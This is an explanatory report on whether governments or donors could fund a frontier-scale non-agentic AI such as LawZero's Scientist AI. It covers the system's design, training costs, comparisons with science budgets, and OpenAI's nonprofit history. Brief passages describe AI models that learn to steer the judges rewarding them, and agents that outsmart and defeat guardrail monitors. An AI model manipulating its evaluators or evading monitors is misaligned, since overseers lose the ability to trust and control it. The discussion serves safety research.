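# Whether public and philanthropic funding can build frontier-scale non-agentic AI

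## What non-agentic AI is and what "frontier-scale" means

Non-agentic AI answers questions and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals by acting in the world. A weather model, for example, estimates the chance of rain but has no goal of causing or preventing it. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents instead, which take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out by writing code, browsing the web or sending email.

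The main proposal for a general non-agentic system is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposed it with colleagues in 2025. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, is developing it with money from donors and, more recently, governments. The AI industry calls the strongest current general models "frontier" models. A system is frontier-scale if its developer trains it with computing power of the same order as those models use, so the threshold rises whenever the largest companies train a model with more computing power.

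### Predicting and acting

*The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

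A predictor can easily be turned into an agent. For example, a program that rates chess positions only predicts, but combining it with a few lines of code that try every legal move and play the one with the best rating makes an agent. Bengio accepts this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he described building an agent from an honest predictor's estimates of how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal safely. LawZero plans this as a later stage. "Non-agentic" therefore describes the trained model, not every system that might be built around it.

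Bengio objects to using an ordinary language model as the predictor because both stages of its training may lead it to pursue goals. Companies first train the model to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. People have goals, so a model that imitates their writing may pick some up. Companies then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic tests rate well. A model rewarded for its effect on a judge may learn to steer the judge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified "implicit agency".

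### What Scientist AI is meant to do

The design centres on a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they concern which words are likely to follow, not whether a claim is true. The Predictor's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% should prove true.

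LawZero wants to use roughly the same raw training text that companies already use, but to sort it before training, a step it calls contextualization. Proven theorems, the outputs of computer programs and direct measurements go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date where known. If a thousand web pages claim that the Earth is flat, the dataset holds a thousand true records of people making the claim. Whether the Earth is flat remains an open variable, and training pushes the network to find the explanation that best fits all the records together, which in this case is that some people falsely believe the Earth is flat.

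The mathematical target is a Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible explanation of the world, and raises the weights of explanations that fit the data well. The answer to a new question is the weighted average of the explanations' predictions. Suppose two theories of a disease remain, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives a patient a 0.9 chance of recovery on some drug, and the second gives 0.2. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Nobody can compute this sum exactly over all possible explanations, so the network approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements relevant to a question, somewhat like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements too.

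The training signal may depend on how well the Predictor fits its fixed dataset, but never on what happens in the world after it answers. LawZero calls this rule consequence invariance.

The founding paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposes three uses for non-agentic AI: a tool for human scientists, a research aid for building later AI more safely, and a guardrail, which estimates whether another AI's proposed action is harmful and can block it. The Predictor's own answers go through the same kind of check. In a toy case from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the surrounding code gets two estimates of the probability of serious harm, one if the answer is released and one if it is withheld. If these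 are 30% and 1%, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. The code compares the logarithm of that ratio with a threshold that people set in advance, and withholds the answer if the logarithm is above the threshold.

### Why its proponents want it built outside the agent companies

The argument is mostly about incentives. An AI that replaces paid work has to plan and act over long stretches, and in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* Bengio described a huge commercial incentive to build one. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues repeats an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has yet invested. Rivalry between companies and between countries strengthens the incentive. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies lack attention more than money,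 because they are so busy making small improvements to the current approach that they feel unable to spare the people and focus for a different one.

LawZero (2025) said at its launch that it had chosen to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio went further and called on the companies' researchers to leave.

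He does not rule out a company training the full system. He said in the interview that companies, governments or philanthropy would have to pay for a frontier-scale version. He prefers a coalition of governments, because he regards safety as a public good and does not want one firm or one state to control very powerful AI.

### Chips, researchers and data

Every large model needs compute, people and data, whoever funds it. Compute means AI chips and the electricity to run them. A training run is the single long computation that produces a model, and its size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

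Bengio wants to begin with models of under 10 billion parameters. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run needs some 86,000 GPU-hours, or 100 chips for five weeks. A run a thousand times larger needs 100,000 chips for the same five weeks. At up to 700 watts each, those chips draw as much as 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Developers also need chips for experiments before the run and for answering questions afterwards.

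Researchers and engineers decide what to compute and make it work at frontier scale. Scientist AI depends heavily on them because parts of its method do not exist yet, and more chips will not supply the missing parts. For example, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

Data limits what a model can learn. In ordinary language models, compute and data tend to grow together, but the Scientist AI papers distinguish their effects. More compute brings the Predictor closer to the ideal posterior for the data it has, while more or better data changes that posterior and narrows the uncertainty. A funder with plenty of chips but poor records of a disease would get, at best, predictions that accurately reflect how little information those records contain.

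### Four goals with different budgets

People who ask whether public money could build frontier AI often mean different things by it, and the bills are far apart. Four goals cover most of what they want, and they are the test for every case that follows:

1. matching the strongest general models
2. following those models by a year or two
3. serving as a guardrail good enough for the agents it checks
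4. leading in particular sciences

Matching the frontier is the most expensive goal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would take billions of dollars, and that his "little nonprofit" could not do it. The spending would also have to continue after the first model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a laboratory that drew level and then stopped spending would fall 8 points behind in about seven months, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics have a similar worry. They say the frontier moves so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

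Matching a model that already exists costs less than advancing the frontier. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a laboratory content to be two years behind needs a sixteenth of the computing in today's largest run, and less if methods have improved since. It may also be able to skip the full run by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. But Bengio's mathematical guarantees for Scientist AI require training from scratch, so a laboratory that starts from a download saves most of the money and loses the guarantees. The top open-weight models also come largely from companies such as China's Z.ai, so the four-month lag is not evidence that a public laboratory could build a comparable model itself.

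A guardrail has no fixed compute requirement, because how capable it must be depends on the agents it monitors. Bengio said in the interview that a guardrail needs less compute than a general model because it specialises in predicting harm, but that an agent smarter than its monitor could find a loophole and defeat it. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when humans should supervise AI agents, cites 2024 research in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. This worked in some settings but failed when the gap in ability grew too large. Nobody has a general figure for how large a gap is safe.

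The lag also varies by field. In hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Fine-tuning an open model into a guardrail, the short-term plan in the 2025 paper, costs a small fraction of a frontier training run, but the builders would start about half a year behind the hacking agents the guardrail has to check. But Wiblin suggested that training a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the total compute bill, and Bengio agreed. Both kinds of guardrail also cost money to run, and that cost rises with every action the agents take.

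Building a leading AI system for one science can be cheap by comparison. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold 2, its 2021 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on 128 cores of Google's own chips for about eleven days, compared with 100,000 chips for five weeks. AlphaFold 2 is clearly non-agentic because it takes a protein's sequence and returns a predicted structure with an estimate of how far to trust it. It mainly needed a good public archive of known structures and people who understood both proteins and neural networks. But it answers only one kind of question and can't help judge whether an agent's next command will damage a hospital's computers. A funder who wants a system that can do that has to pay for much broader knowledge.

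## The cost of a frontier model compared with public science budgets

Estimates of the cost of a frontier model range from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions, mostly because people count different things. The low figures cover a single training run, while the high ones cover everything a leading company spends on computing in a year, including failed experiments and the chips used to serve customers. A donor or minister comparing the cost with that of a telescope or particle accelerator first has to decide which of these expenses the project would cover.

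### From chips to dollars

The computing in a training run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. For an H100, it is about 9.89 × 10^14. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or other chips.

A laboratory that ran 150,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), at 40% of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was about that size. It produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

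A training run that uses 150,000 chips for 2,400 hours takes 360 million GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, so the run would cost between $540 million and $1.1 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $720 million.

The formula can be checked against GPT-4. According to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, these chips would do about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 31%.

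Utilisation depends partly on the engineers' skill. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 20% utilisation, the model in the example above would need twice as many GPU-hours and cost $1.4 billion.

Grok 4 may not hold the record, because companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train their newest models. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. With H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would last almost five months, and renting the chips would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

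### Why a cluster costs about ten times its run

These prices charge a run only for the time it uses the chips. Somebody also has to buy the chips and build the data centre around them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a cluster (the chips, wired together into one system) typically costs about ten times as much as a frontier run on it. Belfield gives both costs by model generation, in 2023 dollars:

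| Generation | Final training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |

Belfield wrote in September 2024, so the later rows are predictions. Poleg's figure for the most expensive run still falls in the GPT-5 row. Either costs have grown more slowly than Belfield expected, or the companies have not disclosed the larger costs.

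The ratio of ten arises because a run takes months, while chips work for years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, about the whole budget of one €30–35 billion plan for a CERN for AI, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. To compare the purchase with a run, Epoch AI converts it into a yearly charge using a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that an owner must earn back each year to repay it with interest over the equipment's working life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings. With operating costs added, the data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year.

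A run that occupies the whole site for 100 days therefore accounts for about $2.3 billion of the purchase price, or a sixteenth. A run of five and a half months accounts for about a tenth. The example of 150,000 chips gives a similar fraction. With the rest of their servers, those chips draw about 0.2 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's price, a site of that size would cost close to $8 billion to build and equip, compared with $720 million to rent the chips for the run. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI modelled a newer generation of chips.

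Electricity is a small part of the total. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model, power for the 100-day run costs about $46 million. Halving the price of power would save only about 3% of the rent. Belfield lists cheap energy among the things Canada, France and Scandinavia could bring to a joint project, but those countries have more to offer if they can connect a large site to the grid quickly.

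OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. For a public project, renting would replace an $8 billion purchase with a $720 million bill, and the laboratory could move to better chips for its next model. But the rent includes the owner's profit. On Epoch AI's figures, owning the chips in the example costs about $1.30 per GPU-hour if they are in use all year, and renting them costs $1.50 to $3.00.

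Renting at this scale also tends to require commitments of several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments at Anthropic. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. A public laboratory that wanted 150,000 connected chips for only 100 days would also be a short-term customer, and would probably pay near the top of Denain and Wu's range or above it.

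Owning chips makes more sense for a laboratory that can use them all year for work such as experiments, later models or university projects. The laboratory could also keep them longer than a company would. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year falls to about $7 billion if the hardware lasts seven years and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three. But a laboratory using seven-year-old chips needs far more of them, and more power, to match a rival's training run.

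### Experiments, staff and customers

The final run is a small part of the computing that goes into a model. Beforehand, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. According to Denain and Wu, final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

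If those shares apply, a laboratory that makes a $720 million training run will spend between $3 billion and $7.5 billion on R&D computing. This is a loose estimate based on three companies, each of which trains several models. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leaders. Only MiniMax fits that expectation, not Z.ai, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models.

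Scientist AI would probably be among the more expensive frontier models to build. A team that builds another chatbot can copy an existing method, but nobody has yet published a complete method for building Scientist AI, so its developers have to find out for themselves what fails. They can do much of this on small models, which limits costs. But methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, so someone also has to pay for large-scale tests.

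Staff cost less than computing. Of the roughly $9.7 billion Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to R&D computing and $2.7 billion to inference (running the finished models for users). The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else. MiniMax and Z.ai, which report staff costs separately, spent 15% and 23% of their totals on staff. These figures include pay in company shares, which a public laboratory can't offer.

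OpenAI's accounts are larger and show a similar pattern. Citing the Financial Times, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. About $19 billion went on R&D and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. TechSpot, a technology news site, adds that the direct cost of serving customers was $7.5 billion and that R&D spending was $7.8 billion in 2024.

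OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The newsletter plausibly infers that most of this was the cost of training models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and serving users that year, and that its commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple the 2025 budget. If the split stayed the same, R&D computing would cost about $25 billion in 2026.

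Anthropic has grown even faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that total for the first half of 2026. Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter, more than the previous two quarters combined.

The cloud companies that own most of the chips spend far more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. In May, Epoch AI described total AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year.

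### Frontier AI beside the largest science projects

All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. The public figures are rounded and roughly in 2025 prices, converted at $1.15 per euro and $1.25 per Swiss franc. For multi-year projects, the yearly figure is an average.

| Item | Total | Per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented run the size of Grok 4's | 0.5–1.1 | – | about 100 days |
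| One-gigawatt AI data centre | 38 to build | 8.5 | several years of use |
| OpenAI's R&D computing (payments to Microsoft) | – | 11 | 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing for all purposes | – | 50 | 2026 |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | – | 700 | 2026 |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | 8 | 0.8 | about 10 years |
| CERN, whole budget | – | 1.6 | every year |
| ITER fusion reactor | 25–30 | 1 | 2007 to the 2030s |
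| James Webb Space Telescope | 13 | 0.5 | about 25 years |
| Apollo programme | 250 | 19 | 1960–1973 |
| Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | 110 | 16 | 2021–2027 |
| US National Science Foundation | – | 9 | every year |

CERN's yearly budget would cover one or two training runs of Grok 4's size on rented hardware, but not the experiments needed to prepare for them. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft more for R&D than the entire budget of the National Science Foundation, which supports research in most fields of American science. Apollo is the only public project in the table that cost more per year than Horizon Europe, and OpenAI alone plans to spend more than twice Apollo's average yearly cost on computing in 2026.

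Several of these comparisons are misleading, including the one with the collider. CERN built the machine once, in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier accelerator, and physicists will have used it for over thirty years by the time it closes, whereas a leading model is out of date within a year. The cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since 2023, roughly doubling every year. A laboratory that spent $5 billion in its first year and matched that growth would need $40 billion in its fourth. Public science budgets rarely grow that fast. NASA's budget rose more than tenfold between 1960 and 1966, during Apollo, but then fell.

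ITER's total cost is close to that of a one-gigawatt data centre, but its members have spread it over decades, while a frontier laboratory would have to spend the money in two or three years. Delay would also do more harm to an AI project. ITER is many years late, but the physics of fusion will be the same when it opens. In AI, Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. If a project lost two years to disputes over sites and contracts, frontier runs would by then use about 25 times as much computing as it had planned for.

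Adjusting Apollo's cost for inflation understates how large a commitment it was. At its peak in 1966, NASA received more than 4% of US federal spending, a share that would be about $300 billion a year today. A rich country or group of countries could clearly afford a frontier laboratory if its politicians gave it the same priority Congress gave the Moon landing.

The $700 billion from the cloud companies is a poor benchmark for a government because most of it pays for things other than frontier models. Axios notes that part goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. The companies also expect to earn the money back by renting out the chips or using them in their own products. A public laboratory that gave its model away would have no such income, and neither does a collider.

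The National Science Foundation and Horizon Europe are also misleading comparisons because they are funders whose money already supports thousands of projects. Paying for a frontier laboratory out of either budget would mean ending much of that other research, so in practice the laboratory needs new money.

Belfield thinks CERN is the wrong comparison because frontier AI, unlike particle physics, has a great deal of military value. Belfield instead compares a joint AI project with the F-35 fighter jet, which the US developed with allies who paid different amounts for different levels of access. By Belfield's figures, the F-35's initial cost of $400 billion is similar to the cost of building and operating a cluster for a training run of 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The F-35 shows that allied governments can find such sums for something they consider vital to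 defence. But it is also notorious for delays and cost overruns, and an AI project justified on defence grounds might be harder to keep non-agentic.

### What a non-agentic project could leave out

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development, when people design and train it, and deployment, when people use it. A research laboratory with no consumer product could skip most of deployment and all advertising. For OpenAI in 2025, that would have removed costs of about $7.5 billion for serving customers and $6 billion for sales and marketing, leaving $20.5 billion.

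But OpenAI's customers also brought in $13 billion, so its investors had to cover $21 billion of its $34 billion in spending. A public copy of OpenAI with no customers would have cost its funders almost exactly the same amount. Leaving out consumer products makes the organisation simpler and removes the pressure to please users, but it saves a funder very little.

The project would still have to pay for some serving, because scientists would query the model and Scientist AI's safety check requires two further probability estimates before it releases an answer. Demand would be highest if the model served as a guardrail for the world's commercial agents, since it would receive a request every time one of them acted. At that volume, serving might cost more than training. The project could reasonably charge the companies that run the agents, but it would then depend on them for income.

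A non-agentic project could also skip training on agent tasks, in which a model practises writing software or using websites and receives rewards for success. Companies don't publish what share of their computing this takes. It costs a lot per FLOP because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which chips do inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume chip utilisation below 20% for reinforcement learning. The project could leave out video generation as well. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final training runs in 2025.

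Scientist AI also requires work that ordinary models don't, which reduces these savings. Some system has to sort the training text into facts and records of what people said. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, about two for reading the text and four for adjusting the network. If a model as large as the Predictor read the whole dataset once to sort it, that would add about a third to the computing of the training run, and writing out the sorted version would add more. Later models could reuse the result, so this work need not be repeated in full.

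A rough budget is $4 billion to $10 billion a year. R&D computing, including a final run the size of Grok 4's, would take $3 billion to $7.5 billion of that, and staff would add a little over a third of the computing cost, the ratio at MiniMax and Z.ai. The National Science Foundation's whole budget is near the top of the total range. Ten governments that shared the cost equally would pay at most $1 billion each in the first year. But that budget covers the computing of a 2025 model, and to stay at the frontier the governments would have to agree to much larger contributions almost every year after that.

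Ordinary science budgets can cover less ambitious projects. A laboratory that follows two years behind the frontier, with a sixteenth of the computing, would pay about $45 million for its run at $2 per GPU-hour. If it ran experiments in the same proportion as before, its R&D computing would cost between $200 million and $470 million, much less than CERN spends in a year. The 10-billion-parameter model that Bengio wants to start with needs about 86,000 GPU-hours for its final run. That would cost about $170,000 at the same rate, which a private foundation could pay with a single grant.

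## OpenAI's nonprofit years and the limits of donations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit funded by donations and is the best-known attempt to do frontier AI research that way. Its founders stopped relying on donations alone in 2019, when running it cost a small fraction of the $4 billion to $10 billion a year that a frontier laboratory would need today.

### What donors promised and what they paid

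Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 because they wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. They announced that donors had committed $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce much more and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

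Donors gave far less than they had pledged. OpenAI (2025) told a court that its tax filings show about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of the pledge. Musk gave about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent, according to the judge's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Microsoft also sold OpenAI computing at a discount in 2016 in exchange for being named as a sponsor.

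For a while OpenAI depended heavily on Elon Musk's donations. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes from November 2017, in which Musk complains that he has supplied 70% of the cash and that people listed on the website have given nothing. When Musk withheld funding late that year during an argument over who would control OpenAI, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. OpenAI might have closed without Hoffman's money.

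### Why the founders turned to investors

In December 2024, OpenAI published emails from 2017 in which its founders explained why they expected costs to rise (OpenAI, 2024). Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that, until recently, a big cluster had let Google run many experiments at once but had not made any single large experiment faster, so a university laboratory could still compete. Then engineers learned to connect hundreds of chips for one experiment. He estimated that this made the smallest cluster needed to compete 10 to 100 times larger.

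In July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The hardware would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, but thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware in total. OpenAI now plans to spend five times that on computing in 2026 alone.

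Donors could have paid for the 5,000 GPUs. In November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and noted that more money would not speed up the work at that point. But $150 million was more than all donors gave in five years, and the founders thought they would eventually need to raise $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes, Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure.

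Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was also losing people, almost entirely over pay. As a nonprofit, it had no shares to offer them. Brockman also reported that the wealthy people he had approached were willing to donate but much keener to invest.

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money. According to the order on FindLaw, the total cap was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would receive its share of the profits only after that. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company.

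Microsoft invested $1 billion that July in return for up to $20 billion of future profits. The investment was 7.5 times what donors gave OpenAI from 2016 to 2020. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, which OpenAI could not release openly during that year. In October, Altman said at a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. For comparison, Fortune (2019) noted that United Way, a large American charity, raised $4.6 billion a year.

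### Did the founders want control or profit?

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that his co-founders had taken his donations for a charity and then built a business for themselves. His best evidence is Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after telling Musk that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a for-profit company. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

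OpenAI's evidence suggests that Musk wanted control. He asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive, and in September 2017 he had his wealth manager register a for-profit company for this purpose. Altman testified that Musk first demanded 90%, DW reported. Sutskever and Brockman refused because they feared Musk would end up with sole control of AGI. They also questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive, and admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had influenced their decisions.

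The cost explanation still holds up fairly well. Sutskever's emails about computing date from June and July 2017, before the argument over shares. Musk still agreed about costs after leaving the board, telling OpenAI in December 2018 that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed billions every year. But costs explain only why OpenAI needed investors, not why it offered them 100 times their money or moved nearly everything out of the nonprofit. A wish for profit probably influenced those terms, as did the need to compete for staff.

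The trial did not settle the question. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

The case also matters to potential donors to a non-agentic laboratory. Brunson, a legal expert, told Fortune (2026) that donors generally can't sue over how a charity later uses their money unless someone lied to them when they gave it. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were for general purposes. Most of his cash had also passed through intermediaries, such as donor-advised funds, which legally own the money once a donor pays it in.

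The judge let the case go to trial anyway. Her order describes a California precedent with a much stronger gift agreement. A donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on specific conditions, and had named another university to receive the money if UCLA broke them. The court let that donor sue. A foundation that wanted its laboratory never to build agents could likewise put that condition in writing and name a second laboratory to receive the money if the first broke it.

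### What donors could pay for now

Giving to AI safety is small compared with the cost of frontier models. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder, spent roughly $46 million on it in 2023, and all donors together spent perhaps $100 million. LawZero raised about $30 million for its launch in 2025. Giving has grown since 2023, but even five times as much would not pay for one training run the size of Grok 4's.

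The largest gifts to science are bigger than the donations OpenAI received in its nonprofit years. Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike, and Penny Knight pledged $2 billion to a cancer institute in Oregon in 2025. John Doerr, a technology investor, and Ann Doerr gave Stanford University $1.1 billion in 2022 for a school of climate and sustainability.

OpenAI's nonprofit is by far the largest potential donor. In October 2025 the company restructured again, removing the profit caps and giving ordinary shares to its investors and to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, which means helping society cope with AI's risks.

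By the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). They consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. The Foundation had started the year with $14 million on hand and gave away $41 million that year.

Spending has since increased. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a new pledge, which OpenAI described as at least $1 billion over the next year for life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and community programmes. By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing.

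The table compares these sums with the $720 million needed to rent the compute for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The last column covers a whole frontier laboratory that spends $5 billion in its first year and doubles its spending every year.

| Source of money | Amount | Training runs | Time it would fund a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donations to OpenAI, 2016–2020 | $133 million | 0.2 | 10 days |
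| AI safety giving in 2023 (rough) | $100 million | 0.1 | 1 week |
| OpenAI Foundation grants, 2025 | $41 million | 0.06 | 3 days |
| OpenAI Foundation commitments, 2026 | $1 billion | 1.4 | 10 weeks |
| The Doerrs' gift to Stanford | $1.1 billion | 1.5 | 11 weeks |
| The Knights' gift in Oregon | $2 billion | 2.8 | 5 months |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment | $25 billion | 35 | 2.5 years |
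| OpenAI Foundation's whole stake | $167 billion | 232 | 5 years |

Even the country's largest charity could keep a laboratory at the frontier for only about five years, and only by selling everything it owned. A laboratory that stays two years behind would be much easier to fund. Its first year would cost roughly $270 million to $630 million, including staff, so the Foundation's $1 billion for 2026 or either of the two university gifts would cover it.

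Donations fell short at OpenAI, but that does not mean they would fall short again. Potential donors had enough money. Musk had a fortune of around $20 billion in 2017, and Bill Gates, whom Musk had approached for a donation, had several times as much. Either could have paid the $150 million Brockman wanted for 2018, but they and others like them were unwilling to give that much to a laboratory whose best-known achievement was a program that played a video game. The founders also gave fundraising little time to succeed, since they announced the capped-profit company 16 months after Brockman wrote down that figure. A donor today can see what large models do, and should find it much easier to believe that the money will produce something.

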